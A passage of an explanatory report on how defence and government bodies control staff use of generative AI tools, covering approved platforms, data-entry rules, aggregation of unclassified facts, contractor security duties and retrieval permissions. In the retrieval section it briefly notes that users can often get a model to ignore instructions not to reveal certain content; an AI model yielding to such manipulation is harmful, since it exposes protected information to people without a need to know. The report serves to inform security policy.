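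Hardly anyone could follow the exclusion of personal information exactly, either. The Navy's guide counts office telephone numbers, office e-mail addresses and badge numbers as personal information, though staff may fax them. Under that definition, a memo with a name and number at the foot may not go into GenAI.mil, and nor may most of the Navy's correspondence. The Marine Corps message gives no definition or threshold, so staff will have to decide for themselves what to leave out. Once they have ignored the rule for signature blocks, they will find it easier to ignore for a roster.

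The Marine Corps does not explain why a platform may be used for export-controlled drawings but not for a leave roster. The most likely reason is legal, since American agencies review systems for privacy separately from security. For example, *GEARS can now include PII and PHI, use caution*, published by DVIDS, the US military's media service, reports that the Army's GEARS system, which routes documents for approval, could process personal and health data once officials had approved its privacy impact assessment. Such an assessment covers how a system collects, keeps and shares this data. Users still had to include as little of it as possible and check that everyone on the route needed to see it.

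If GenAI.mil simply lacks such an approval, the ban is due more to unfinished paperwork than to a technical weakness, and a privacy officer could help to lift it. This is a guess, but if it is right, ISOO seems to have been wrong to leave that officer off its list.

### Rules in the Coast Guard, Australia and Britain

The US Coast Guard's one-page *Guide to USCG-Authorized Generative AI Tools* (2025) lists the data allowed in each of three tools. CamoGPT and NIPRGPT could take CUI and material with the older label "for official use only" (FOUO). DHSChat, run by the Coast Guard's parent department, DHS, could also take personal data, law-enforcement information and "sensitive security information", a category used mainly for transport security.

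A clerk with a crew list could see from this table which tool to use. The Marine Corps, by contrast, bars crew lists from GenAI.mil but does not name a tool that is allowed to handle them, so a Marine in a hurry has a strong incentive to break the rule.

The table also has faults. It limits DHSChat to CUI with "no special designations" but then allows several categories that look like special designations. An asterisk refers readers to each tool's rules of behaviour for the types of data it may not take, and the Coast Guard warns on a separate page that these rules differ. One of the table's three columns is out of date because the Air Force has since closed NIPRGPT.

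US agencies usually set stricter rules for commercial chatbots. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reported in *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) that all 12 agencies it examined restricted generative AI in some way. The Department of Homeland Security and the General Services Administration allowed only publicly available information in commercial tools.

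Australian federal government staff may now put OFFICIAL information, which covers routine business, into public generative AI tools if their own agency's policy allows it, under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Using public generative AI tools safely and responsibly*. The government published an advisory on OFFICIAL information and generative AI on 7 October 2025, listed in the Department of Home Affairs' *Protective Security Policy Advisories under the PSPF* (2025). Mallesons' *Not sensitive?* describes this as a move away from an earlier, more cautious position, and notes that the higher levels (OFFICIAL: Sensitive, PROTECTED, SECRET and TOP SECRET) remain excluded.

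The permission also depends on who hosts the tool. The Department of Home Affairs publishes a list of certified providers, which includes Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, and Google with Gemini, and requires agencies to assess any other provider before giving staff access. Agencies therefore approve tools in advance, and staff have to judge only the text. Australia's Department of Finance adopted this division of responsibility in guidance issued in March and April 2026. According to IDM's *FOI Reveals Finance AI Recordkeeping Rules*, the classification of the data determines which tool a staff member may use, whatever the task.

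Australia has been slower with its more sensitive material. The Digital Transformation Agency (2025) recommends "enterprise-grade" tools for it, which usually means versions an agency buys and manages itself. After the October advisory, Home Affairs was still discussing the policy for PROTECTED information with suppliers, according to iTnews' *Home Affairs to unleash AI on sensitive government data*.

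Britain's scale also starts at OFFICIAL, which covers nearly all civil-service work. In 2023 guidance, the British government told civil servants never to enter into public tools any information that was classified or sensitive, or that revealed government intentions not yet public. Since OFFICIAL is itself a classification, a strict reader would conclude that almost nothing unpublished may be entered, although Australian officials may enter text with the same label. The rule about intentions is the most useful part, because staff applying it have to consider what an outsider could learn from the text, whatever its label.

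| Tool | Rule-maker | May go in | May not go in |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenAI.mil | Marine Corps; Navy | CUI | Personal and health data; classified information |
| DHSChat | Coast Guard, 2025 | CUI without special designations; FOUO; personal data; law-enforcement and transport-security information | Types excluded in the tool's rules of behaviour |
| ChatGPT at HHS | HHS | Information outside the barred categories | CUI; personal and health data; internal deliberations; classified information |
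| Commercial tools | DHS and General Services Administration, as reported by GAO | Publicly available information | Everything else |
| Public tools, subject to hosting rules | Australian government | OFFICIAL, if the agency allows it | OFFICIAL: Sensitive and above |

### Aggregation

Each of these rules applies to one text at a time. None of them covers what several permitted texts reveal together.

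NASA's regulation, printed as LegalFix's *§ 1203.302*, restates the conditions under which US officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items. Together, the items must reveal an additional association or relationship that they do not reveal individually, and that relationship must meet the ordinary standards for classification. A thousand fuel receipts would not qualify unless together they revealed something such as which airfield a squadron is moving to. An official with original classification authority must make the decision, either for the particular case or in a guide that others apply.

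Specialists disagree about how readily a government should classify a compilation of public information. Some argue that classifying it protects nothing, because a foreign intelligence service can collect the same items. Others reply that collecting them takes effort and a sense of which items matter, and that a government should not do this work for its opponents. Cheap AI has strengthened both arguments, since an opponent can now sort public material with little effort, and a staff officer can accidentally produce the finished compilation in one afternoon.

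GAO's *DOD Needs to Address Security Risks of Publicly Accessible Information* (2025) describes a scenario, built from public material alone, in which a hostile actor combines press releases, news reports, social-media posts and ship coordinates to project a vessel's route, then attacks it with drones or sabotages it in port. GAO also found that nine of ten Defense Department components did not consistently train staff on the risks of public digital information across all relevant security areas. Many GenAI.mil users have probably never learned to look for dangerous combinations of information.

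Defense officials told GAO in 2025 that a generative model could itself combine unclassified information from its training data and unintentionally output classified information. Because the model absorbs that data before anyone uses it, careful prompting offers no protection. GAO reported the concern without citing an actual case, but the mechanism is plausible.

A planner who asks an AI tool a harmless question might receive a sentence that describes a secret programme correctly, or one that is merely a good guess. If she knows the truth and corrects the mistakes in the chat, she adds real classified information to what was only speculation.

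### An example with a unit, a date and a port

Suppose an army plans to send a bridging company, engineers who build temporary bridges for vehicles, to an allied country. The move is classified Secret until ministers announce it. A transport clerk who doesn't know about the plan has three facts from unclassified sources. Her base's public website describes the 212th Bridging Company, a bus contract shows that someone on the base needs transport on 6 May, and a customs form names Port Marrin, which the army uses all year.

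Each fact passes the ordinary checks because no paper is marked classified, the chatbot is allowed to handle CUI, and the papers contain no personal data. During the morning, the clerk asks the chatbot to shorten the description of the company for a leaflet, draft an e-mail to the bus firm about 6 May, and explain the form for Port Marrin. Then, in the same chat, she asks for a short summary of her current work. The chatbot replies that the 212th Bridging Company will leave for Port Marrin on 6 May.

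This summary meets the conditions for a classified compilation. It links a company, a date and a port, which none of the three papers does, and an opponent who learns of the link can infer that the army expects to cross a river, and roughly when. If the responsible official has classified the movement as Secret, the clerk now has a Secret sentence on a system accredited for CUI. The model had no special knowledge, and the buses might have had another purpose. It linked the facts only because they were in the same conversation, but an accurate guess can be as useful to an opponent as a leaked order.

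It is harder to say when the spill happened. The summary is the obvious moment, but the three facts were already together in the chat history, where any reader could have connected them. On a strict view, the clerk completed the compilation when she asked about the customs form. If three clerks had each entered one fact in a separate chat, the platform's whole storage should not count as a compilation, because by that standard every unclassified military network would be Secret. But if an agent had permission to search all three chats, whether the facts formed a compilation would again be a serious question.

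The clerk can avoid the problem by leaving one of the facts out of the chat. If she writes "the unit" and adds the name by hand on a classified system, the chat contains only the facts that somebody needs buses and that the army uses a port. This fails if she has already uploaded the leaflet that names the company. It also works only because her facts were unclassified to begin with. If she had taken the date from the Secret movement order, the order's marking would apply, and removing the names would not make the rest safe to enter.

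She has no reason to take this care, however, because under the need-to-know rule nobody has told her about the planned movement, so she cannot see the danger. The planners could not warn her about Port Marrin without hinting at the secret. Instead, they can issue a standing instruction to everyone on the base, long before any particular operation, never to combine a unit's name with a date and place of travel in an unclassified chat.

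### Who marks what the tool writes

ISOO Notice 2026-01 does not cover who must mark text produced by an AI tool. The services have largely left this to the user. The Marine Corps holds users accountable for any product they derive from GenAI.mil, and the Coast Guard tells its staff that they are ultimately responsible for the information in products they make with generative AI. The Department of Defense's 2026 awareness course instructs everyone to label all files with the appropriate classification markings. Executive Order 13526 requires anyone who carries a classification over into a new document to be identifiable by name and position or by a personal identifier, which suggests that a person should be responsible for the markings even when a chatbot writes the text.

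A user can mark an AI summary correctly when she supplied all the material herself, since the summary takes the highest marking among the passages it draws on. When the tool uses retrieval, she has to guess unless it shows her its sources and their markings. She cannot trace a sentence that comes from the model's training data. Even careful copying of markings gives the wrong result for a compilation, where unclassified facts can become classified when combined. The clerk's three papers were all unclassified, so her summary would be marked unclassified too.

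Users who are unsure may mark everything CUI. This protects them from blame, but colleagues who see the label on routine documents will stop taking it seriously. In September 2026, when ISOO explained its new rules on CUI waivers, it told agencies to designate and mark CUI accurately and consistently, citing the use of AI as one reason.

Software could suggest a marking, and Deputy Secretary Feinberg's pilot of AI-aided classification may show how well this works. On the unclassified network, though, neither this software nor a model's refusals could catch the clerk's summary, because the guide needed to recognise it as classified is probably classified too.

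## Providing an approved AI tool and restricting the others

Rules about what staff can enter into an AI tool help only those who have a tool they are allowed to use. An organisation can block public tools, grant exceptions to the block, or supply its own approved tool. In the summer of 2025, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) barred staff from commercial chatbots and offered them DHSChat, while its cybersecurity agency, CISA, let its acting director use ChatGPT under an exception.

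### Blocking public tools

Blocking unapproved AI tools costs little and can take effect within hours. It works even on people who have never read the policy, and it stops text they should not have pasted from leaving the network. However, administrators can block only the sites they know about, and a contracting officer with forty pages to summarise can still use his phone. If the block leads him to do so, the organisation also loses the ability to log what he shares and filter it for sensitive data.

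A block stops harmless uses too, and in 2023 the Pentagon decided against a general ban. Its interim guidance that year came from Task Force Lima, which the department had set up in August to study generative AI. According to DefenseScoop's *New interim DOD guidance ‘delves into the risks’ of generative AI*, the department urged its components to document the risks of each use and justify any risks they accepted. Staff could not enter classified or controlled unclassified information into public tools, and anything else they entered had to be approved for public release. The task force's commander, Navy Captain M. Xavier Lugo, said that public models were still useful for tasks such as writing first drafts, and that some people in the department were experimenting with them.

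The rule on public release was stricter than it looks, because an employee who asks a chatbot to draft a letter has to describe the letter, and nobody has approved that description for release. Staff who used the tools as Lugo suggested were probably following a looser rule, entering only what did not seem sensitive. If so, they were judging for themselves what was sensitive, which prior approval should have made unnecessary.

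The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, took a similar approach in June 2024. In his *Chief Information Officer Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* (2024), he discouraged commands from banning the tools and told them to weigh benefits against risks. He gave users "sole responsibility" for what they entered and told them to expect no privacy. That is a lot to ask of soldiers, who usually know less than anyone else involved about where a public AI service keeps its data.

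### DeepSeek on Pentagon computers

In the last week of January 2025, a chatbot from the Chinese company DeepSeek reached the top of Apple's download chart. Defense Department employees used it on their work computers for at least two days before the department moved to shut off access, according to Katrina Manson and Jordan Robertson's *Pentagon Staff Used DeepSeek's Chatbot for Days Before Block* (Bloomberg, 2025). The article cites a defence official and another person, both unnamed. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the Pentagon's networks, did not comment.

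According to The Star's *Pentagon workers used DeepSeek's chatbot for days before block* (2025), DISA began blocking the DeepSeek website late on Tuesday 28 January, after defence officials had raised concerns. The next day some employees saw a "Website Blocked" notice, while others could still reach the site. The Navy had prohibited all use of DeepSeek the previous Friday, so its ban was in force for four days before the blocking began. The Air Force had no specific guidance on DeepSeek, only a general ban on putting sensitive information into commercial tools without approval.

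DeepSeek's software had also reached defence staff in other ways, with different risks. People who used the website sent their prompts to the company, which under its privacy policy stores user data on servers in China, subject to Chinese law. Some personnel had been downloading an earlier DeepSeek release to their workstations since autumn 2024. A downloaded model can run without contacting its maker, so those prompts may never have left the machine. The concern in that case is what the code might do. Security teams had not objected to the downloads because they had not realised that the code came from China. Thousands more people used a DeepSeek model through Ask Sage, an authorised platform. Its founder, Nicolas Chaillan, said that it did not connect them directly to Chinese servers, though he was defending his own product.

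The story is good evidence that a network block can come days after a new tool becomes popular, but weak evidence of a leak, since neither source described what anyone had typed. Some of the employees may not have broken an AI rule, because the 2023 guidance allowed those outside the Navy to put publicly released text into public chatbots, and the department had not yet told everyone to treat Chinese ones differently.

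The following month, Senator Ted Budd and colleagues wrote to the department's chief information officer to ask how many employees had connected to Chinese servers through DeepSeek, whether the app had been removed from all devices, and how DISA assessed the risk that those servers had extracted sensitive information (Senator Budd's office, 2025). They requested answers by 4 March 2025, but the department does not appear to have published any. In the letter, Budd (2025) also cited a 2023 report on the department's use of mobile applications as a sign that misuse of apps on defence devices may go beyond isolated incidents.

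### Allowing exceptions

Some staff need a tool that everyone else should avoid. An intelligence analyst may have to test a foreign chatbot, and a press officer may work all day with text that is already public. If they can apply for an exception, the security office knows who is using which tool.

Exceptions usually go wrong because an office approves a person and a tool, but the risk comes from the information entered. CISA's acting director had permission to use ChatGPT, and officials say he then uploaded contracting files to it. Senior people are the most likely to get an exception and to hold sensitive files, but they may not be the most careful. ITPro's *CISA’s interim chief uploaded sensitive documents to a public version of ChatGPT* cites a survey by BlackFog, a company that sells software to prevent data theft, in which 69% of top executives were happy to put speed before privacy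 in many cases.

A better exception would be based on the data involved. Under the Army's 2024 guidance, commands that wanted to build or retrain a model with government data on a commercial network first needed Garciga's approval. They had to state which data they would use, how they would process and protect it, and which outside companies were involved. Garciga did not require this for everyday prompts, where it would be impractical. But an office could answer the same questions once, when it grants an exception, add an end date, and leave the data-loss filter set to block.

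### Supplying an approved tool

Of these choices, only supplying a tool lets the contracting officer summarise his forty pages on a system his employer controls. It also lets the organisation log how the tool is used and negotiate the provider's terms.

DHS announced its ban on commercial AI tools together with a replacement. In June 2025 it told staff to stop using the commercial tools for work and cancel any subscriptions, which suggests that some of them had been paying for a chatbot. *Coast Guard updates policy on using Generative AI tools* (Murray, 2025) passed this order on to Coast Guard members. It also directed them to optional training sessions that week and to DHSChat, which had just opened to the whole Coast Guard, so they could switch tools the same day.

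An approved tool can still fail to replace the public ones. Most staff can compare it with the chatbot they use at home, so they quickly notice if it is slower or handles fewer kinds of work. GenAI.mil opened without ChatGPT, which gave anyone who preferred ChatGPT a reason to use it elsewhere. The ban on personal data also leaves a gap, because the petty officer with the leave roster is not allowed to use the approved chatbot for it.

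A good tool might even create new mistakes. People who paste CUI into an approved chatbot all day may find it natural to do the same in the evening with the version they have at home. This seems plausible but would be hard to measure.

During 2026 the US services moved towards a single platform. The Navy's heads of acquisition and information technology ordered the switch to GenAI.mil. By late March the Department of the Air Force had also adopted it for the Air Force and the Space Force, according to CDO Magazine's *US Navy Mandates GenAI.mil for Enterprise CUI, IL5 AI Use* (2026). A single platform lets the Pentagon negotiate one set of terms and teach one set of limits, and people who change posts keep the tool they know. But staff lose the alternatives. The Air Force closed NIPRGPT three weeks after GenAI.mil opened, which gave its users very little time to move their work or learn what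 they could enter in the new tool.

### How often staff use unapproved tools

In the BlackFog survey, 49% of workers admitted to using AI tools at work without approval. ITPro adds that they often shared sensitive data with free versions of the tools, but does not give the sample size, the countries or the wording of the questions. BlackFog sells protection against this behaviour, so it benefits from a high figure. The measure is also broad, because someone who once asked ChatGPT to reword an invitation counts the same as someone who uploads contracts every week. But the figure could be too low, since people who fear for their jobs may not admit to unapproved use.

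There are other ways to measure this besides surveys, but they measure different things. Security vendors can count the prompts that their software flags on customers' computers, but the count depends on what the software classifies as sensitive, and it covers only companies worried enough to buy the product. Researchers can read chat logs to see what people actually typed, but they often can't tell whether the user was at work or whether an employer had approved the tool.

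The measured rate of exposure depends as much on the unit counted as on the method. Suppose that 1,000 employees each send 200 prompts a year, and 500 of the employees paste protected information into one prompt each. A survey would correctly show that 50% of staff had exposed protected information, while a vendor counting prompts would correctly report one in 400.

None of these rates carries over directly to a defence force. A company might count customer lists and source code as sensitive, while a defence ministry must also count controlled unclassified information (CUI), which includes a large share of its everyday paperwork. That should make the military rate higher. But defence staff consent to monitoring whenever they log on and can lose their clearance over a serious mistake, which should lower the rate. Classified text sits on separate networks, so it should rarely reach a public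 chatbot, but leaking one Secret paragraph may do more harm than leaking a thousand customer records. The net effect of these differences is unknown.

The public military figures mostly measure how much staff use the approved tool. The department has published counts of users and prompts on GenAI.mil, but they don't show how many prompts broke a rule. Even a very low error rate would produce many cases. If one in 10,000 of the 57 million prompts GenAI.mil had handled by May 2026 contained something barred, that would be 5,700 prompts.

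Official inventories do not fill the gap. GAO found that the number of generative AI projects at 11 civilian agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024, but it left out the Defense Department, which is exempt from the public inventories. Inventories of official projects also miss employees who use their own accounts.

### Whether an approved tool reduces unapproved use

Organisations often justify providing an approved AI tool by arguing that staff will then stop using others. A growing number of GenAI.mil users doesn't show whether they do, because one person can use both. The BlackFog figures, as reported by ITPro, don't show it either, because they don't separate workers whose employer supplies a tool from workers whose employer doesn't.

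The DeepSeek episode suggests that providing an approved tool is not enough to keep staff off other tools. Thousands of defence staff could use a DeepSeek model through Ask Sage, but others still went to the Chinese website. They may not have had access to Ask Sage, or may never have heard of it. Some were probably curious about an app that was all over the news, and an approved tool does little to stop people from trying another one out of curiosity.

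The Navy could use its move to GenAI.mil to test whether an approved tool reduces the use of public chatbots. Its commands had three months to switch, so some presumably moved weeks before others. The Navy could compare visits to public chatbot sites from early and late movers. If visits fell first in the commands that moved first, the new tool was probably the cause. Office logs would not show use on personal phones, so the Navy would also need to survey people anonymously and ask what they used before. Until someone does such a study, the best reason to expect a benefit is that many people break rules to get a job done, and an approved tool lets them do the job legally.

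### Contract terms on data

An employee who opens a personal account with a public chatbot accepts the provider's standard terms, but an organisation that buys a tool can negotiate them. Four terms matter most for protected information.

The contract should say how long the provider keeps prompts, files and answers, and whether the limit also covers backups and copies that staff have taken for review. A short retention period limits the damage from a mistake, but security staff can't find out what an employee entered if nobody keeps a record. The provider should therefore delete the data quickly while the organisation keeps its own log on an accredited system.

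The contract for an approved AI tool should bar the provider from training any model, not just "public" ones, on the customer's data, including anything it collects as feedback. A user who clicks a thumbs-down button may be sending the provider the whole conversation.

The AI provider's engineers and abuse reviewers sometimes need to read users' conversations. The customer should know who can do so, whether they hold a clearance, whether they work for a subcontractor, and whether the customer will receive a record each time this happens.

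Where a provider keeps data largely determines which government can demand it. DeepSeek's policy was unusually clear about where it kept data. Other contracts need closer reading, because a provider may store data in one country, process it in a second and answer support calls from a third.

A firm that works for the government can have trouble getting such terms from its own suppliers. In early 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the US government, asked for comments on a draft contract clause about AI. Contractors would have to ensure that their service providers comply, even when a company outside the contract owns and runs the AI, according to Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors*. The law firm advised contractors to check whether the clause conflicts with their existing commercial agreements. A large contractor might persuade an AI company to change its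 terms, but a five-person firm with a monthly subscription almost certainly could not.

Good terms give the customer a claim against the provider, but they can't erase what a reviewer has already read, and they don't make a system fit for information above its accreditation.

### Contractors who put CUI into commercial AI tools

Defence companies hold large amounts of CUI, and most of their staff work on company computers, outside the department's own protections. According to National Law Review, contractors may use ChatGPT if the use complies with their contracts and their own policies, but the information they enter may fall under the provider's terms.

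The main contract rule is clause 252.204-7012 of the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024). It applies to controlled unclassified information (CUI) that the Defense Department marks and provides, and to CUI that the contractor produces or uses for the contract, so a contractor may have to protect information that has no label. The contractor's own systems must meet NIST SP 800-171, a federal standard with 110 security requirements.

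A contractor that intends to use an outside cloud service to store, process or transmit this information must ensure that the service meets the equivalent of the Moderate baseline in FedRAMP, the government's security approval scheme for cloud services. The service must have either a FedRAMP authorisation at Moderate or High, or an outside assessment confirming that it meets every Moderate control, according to Crowell & Moring's *No Longer Cloudy*. Moderate is a lower standard than IL5, the level of GenAI.mil, so a supplier can legally put a drawing on a less protected AI service than the one used by the Army office that sent it.

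Suppose an engineer at a small machine shop pastes the tolerances from an Army drawing into a consumer chatbot to convert the units. The shop could argue that it never intended to use the chatbot, since the engineer acted alone and against company policy. That argument is much weaker if managers knew the engineer regularly did this and took no action.

The shop probably has to report what happened, whatever its managers intended. Under DFARS 252.204-7012, a "compromise" includes unintentional disclosure to unauthorised persons, and a contractor must report a cyber incident within 72 hours of discovering it. The clause also covers incidents that affect the information on a system, so it would be risky for the shop to decide it need not report because its own system is unharmed and the drawing is still there.

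To file the report, the shop needs a type of digital certificate that the department has approved, and a firm that has never reported anything may not have one. The shop must also review which data and accounts the incident affected, and preserve images of the affected systems for at least 90 days after reporting. A subcontractor must give the incident report number to the company that hired it.

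The shop would have to get any outside cloud service it uses for such drawings to accept similar duties to report incidents, preserve evidence and give investigators access. A consumer chatbot provider is unlikely to have agreed to this with a machine shop. The duty to preserve evidence is also hard to reconcile with short retention, since a service that deletes every prompt immediately has little to preserve.

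Breaking these rules can be expensive even without a leak. On 3 November 2026 the Justice Department announced a $13 million settlement with ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, which make equipment for the Army, the Missile Defense Agency and NASA. According to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026), the government alleged that ILC had billed it while knowingly failing to meet the security requirements in its contracts. For about 20 months, ILC had allegedly kept engineering and manufacturing documents with an outside cloud provider without ensuring that the provider met the Moderate baseline. The case didn't involve AI, and ILC did not admit liability. But an AI service that processes drawings is also an outside cloud provider, so the government could make the same allegation against a contractor that uses one.

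ILC's former director of cybersecurity brought the case as a whistleblower and will receive $2.35 million. Outside consultants had told the company in 2018 and again in 2024 that its systems lacked dozens of the required controls. The case is relevant to any company whose security staff have warned in writing about unapproved chatbots.

### CMMC during the pause

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is the department's programme for checking that contractors meet these requirements. The final contract rule of September 2025 bars contracting officers from awarding a contract that requires a CMMC status to a company without that status (Federal Register, 2025). Most of the programme's enforcement power was to come in Phase 2, which would have required many companies holding CUI to pass an assessment by an outside firm.

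On 13 July 2026 the department suspended Phase 2, four months before it was due. The chief information officer cited "significant and often prohibitive burdens" on contractors, especially small ones, according to Holland & Knight's *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (2026). The Office of the Assistant Secretary of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), a temporary change to the purchasing rules, told contracting officers to remove the suspended requirements from solicitations and existing contracts. A memo on 3 September confirmed the pause, which was still in place in mid-November.

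| Requirement | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| DFARS 252.204-7012, including FedRAMP Moderate equivalence and 72-hour reports | In force |
| NIST SP 800-171, Revision 2 | In force |
| CMMC Phase 1: the contractor assesses itself | In force |
| CMMC Phase 2: an outside firm assesses the contractor | Suspended since 13 July 2026 |

The pause therefore leaves the machine shop's duties unchanged but removes the assessor, one of the people who might have noticed a breach. An assessor would have asked about AI tools even if nobody had pasted a drawing into one. Coalfire Federal's *AI and CUI* explains that an assessment covers an assistant such as Microsoft 365 Copilot as soon as the assistant can open a document library that contains CUI. Coalfire Federal sells such assessments, but its reading follows from the general rule that an assessment covers anything that processes, stores or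 transmits CUI.

Large contractors may keep asking their suppliers for outside assessments anyway. Redspin, another assessment company, surveyed defence contractors in the summer of 2026. Only 23.3% of prime contractors, which contract directly with the government, were relaxing the Phase 2 requirements for their subcontractors, and 39.5% had not decided, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026). Redspin benefits if companies keep buying assessments, and the firms that answer its survey are probably more interested in certification than other firms.

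Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) reports that Congress has ordered the department to write a security framework for the AI it acquires and to build that framework into DFARS and CMMC. The framework covers companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department, so it would do little about a supplier's engineer who uses a chatbot subscription for work.

Small firms complain most about the markings. At a House hearing on 18 November, contractors said CUI labels were so inconsistent that companies end up securing whole packages of data to protect a small part of them. The head of SmartCert, a company of five, said it had been quoted just under $200,000 to prepare for and pass an outside assessment. According to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*, he added that the department's CMMC reform task force saw clearer marking as the best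 way to reduce the number of companies facing such costs. The task force had set out several short- and medium-term steps by late October, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

Two of the witnesses proposed secure online environments where suppliers could work with sensitive information without building their own systems to store it. For AI, that would mean giving the machine shop's engineer an approved tool as well. A third witness, who co-owns a precision manufacturer, thought such environments could help but pointed out that the shop floor would still need printed drawings.

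## Limiting what an approved AI tool can reach and share

Staff and contractors who use only approved tools, and enter only information those tools may hold, can still expose that information to one another. A clerk can share an assistant without remembering which documents she uploaded to it, and a contracting officer can give an agent access to his whole mailbox when it needs only one folder. Such exposure can happen without an attacker and without the information leaving the accredited system.

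### How retrieval finds a document

Before anyone asks a question, the retrieval software reads the files, mail and sites that administrators have connected to it and splits each document into passages. It usually converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It stores these lists in an index, which also records the file each passage came from.

When a supply sergeant asks "Which trucks can't deploy next month?", the software converts her question into numbers in the same way and looks for passages with similar numbers, so it can find a report titled "Readiness shortfalls" even though she used neither word. It then checks whether her account may open the file. Microsoft 365 Copilot applies access controls and sensitivity labels at this point and does not bypass the user's existing permissions, according to Daymark's *Microsoft 365 Copilot in GCC High*. The software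 adds the permitted passages to the prompt, and the model writes an answer from them.

If the software removes passages the user isn't allowed to see before it calls the model, the model cannot reveal them. But a developer in a hurry may let the tool read everything through one account with broad access and instruct the model not to tell certain users certain things. Users can often get the model to ignore such an instruction. Some tools also keep a copy of the permissions in the index and refresh it on a schedule, so someone who loses access to a file in the morning may still get answers from it that afternoon.

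In *Are LLMs Too Smart for Their Own Good?*, Ahmadi, Green and colleagues (2024), who work for a defence contractor, argue that retrieval makes access much easier to control than training a model on the documents would. They compare retrieval to a librarian looking things up. Retrieval has this advantage only if the permissions are right. A permission check can confirm that a sergeant is able to open a report without establishing that she has a need to know or, for controlled unclassified information (CUI), a lawful government purpose.

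### A folder shared too widely

A captain wants to share a folder with three colleagues, but adding them individually is tedious, so he gives everyone in the organisation access. This does no harm for two years because nobody else knows the folder exists. Then the organisation connects an AI tool to its files, and anyone who asks it a question about the subject may receive a summary of the captain's documents.

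In this case the permission check worked and nobody attacked the system, but people without a need to know have read the file. Usually there is no spill either, because the file never left a system authorised to hold it, so security staff who look only for spills will miss the problem.

Summit 7's *Copilot for GCC High*, written for defence contractors, says an organisation with excess access is like a studio apartment, where one entrance opens onto everything. The consultancy argues that Copilot exposes existing excess access far more efficiently than an ordinary search does. Armor's *Securing AI at Scale with Microsoft Copilot and Purview* lists old files, loosely shared folders and sensitive documents without the right label among the things Copilot can reach. Both companies sell help with this problem, but a government investigation supports their claims.

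In November 2023 an employee of a medical centre run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) complained that anyone searching the internal network for a colleague could find that colleague's documents. Investigators who repeated the search found performance evaluations, complete bank account details, and patients' names with their scheduled procedures, none of which they needed for their work, according to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Improper Sharing of Sensitive Information on Cloud-Based Collaborative Applications* (2025). They used an ordinary search box without any AI. The department had not authorised those systems to hold some of the information, so there were spills as well.

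In July 2024 VA had more than 200,000 sites on SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing software, and more than 142,000 people administering them. One administrator could not monitor the roughly 800 pages at a single facility. The department had made new Teams workspaces private by default, but users could change who had access to their files, and the privacy and security officers the investigators interviewed did not check permissions. The investigators showed how easy it was to find exposed files, but they didn't count them, so their work doesn't show how common such files were.

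### Permission failures at the Air Force and the Army

In autumn 2025 the Air Force Personnel Center's IT directorate e-mailed airmen about a "critical" exposure of personal and health information "related to USAF SharePoint permissions". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Investigating Privacy Compromise on SharePoint Sites* reports that the e-mail announced a block on all Air Force SharePoint sites. The service had reported more than 6,000 sites and libraries in 2022. The magazine understood, however, that the Air Force kept using SharePoint while it worked on the problem. A spokesperson confirmed that the e-mail was authentic but did not say what had gone wrong with the permissions.

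The following June, the Department of the Air Force's *Guidance Memorandum (GM) to Air Force Instruction (AFI) 33-332* (2026) announced that one of the department's programme offices will supply tools that let the owners of SharePoint and Teams sites enforce the rules, so that "only properly governed content is discoverable". The memorandum does not refer to the 2025 exposure. It also leaves the work to site owners, whom VA had relied on without success, though better tools may help them.

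The Army found a more serious gap in its Next Generation Command and Control platform (NGC2), which connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. Anduril, a maker of drones and military software, was building a prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller firms. On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorising the prototype, wrote that any authorised user could open all applications and data, whatever their clearance or operational need. The system also kept no log of what users did, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025).

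Pomerleau reports in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* that Chiulli also warned of "data spillage" and of a rush to add features without oversight. Anduril called the memo an outdated snapshot, and Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, described the memo as part of the normal process of finding and fixing flaws. The companies had a commercial interest in playing down the memo, but early prototypes often lack controls that their makers add later.

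An Army official said in Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) that by August 2026 every application went through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before joining the platform. Those checks deal with faulty software and would not necessarily reveal that a transport officer can open an intelligence file.

Neither failure is known to have involved AI. The Air Force blamed permissions, and the access problems Chiulli described in NGC2, where the Army expects to run AI, were missing rules and logs. But an AI assistant that retrieves whatever its user can open would have made the exposed files much easier to find.

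### Projects, custom assistants and saved chats

Staff can also make documents accessible to others through the AI tool itself. ChatGPT Mil launched on GenAI.mil with chat, files, projects and custom GPTs. According to *Perilous Surrender*, a Savage Minds essay critical of the Pentagon's enthusiasm for AI, a project keeps its files and conversations together for months. A custom GPT is an assistant that a user sets up with standing instructions and optional uploaded files. Google's Agent Designer, on the same portal, lets staff build agents without programming, for jobs such as drafting award submissions, according to Executive Gov's *Google Adds Agent Designer to Gemini for Government*.

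An adjutant might build an award-writing assistant, upload twenty successful submissions as examples, and share it with her battalion. She thinks of it as a writing aid, but a colleague may be able to ask it what one submission said about a particular soldier. Uploading a file makes a copy, and the permissions on the original folder normally don't carry over, so the assistant can still quote the copy if she later locks the folder.

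Shared projects and workspaces expose information more gradually. Someone who joins a project in its sixth month can usually read the files and chats from the first, including anything a colleague regrets pasting in. Members who move to another post often keep their access because nobody remembers to remove it. When a user shares a saved chat to show a colleague the final answer, the colleague may also receive everything the user typed or attached earlier in the chat.

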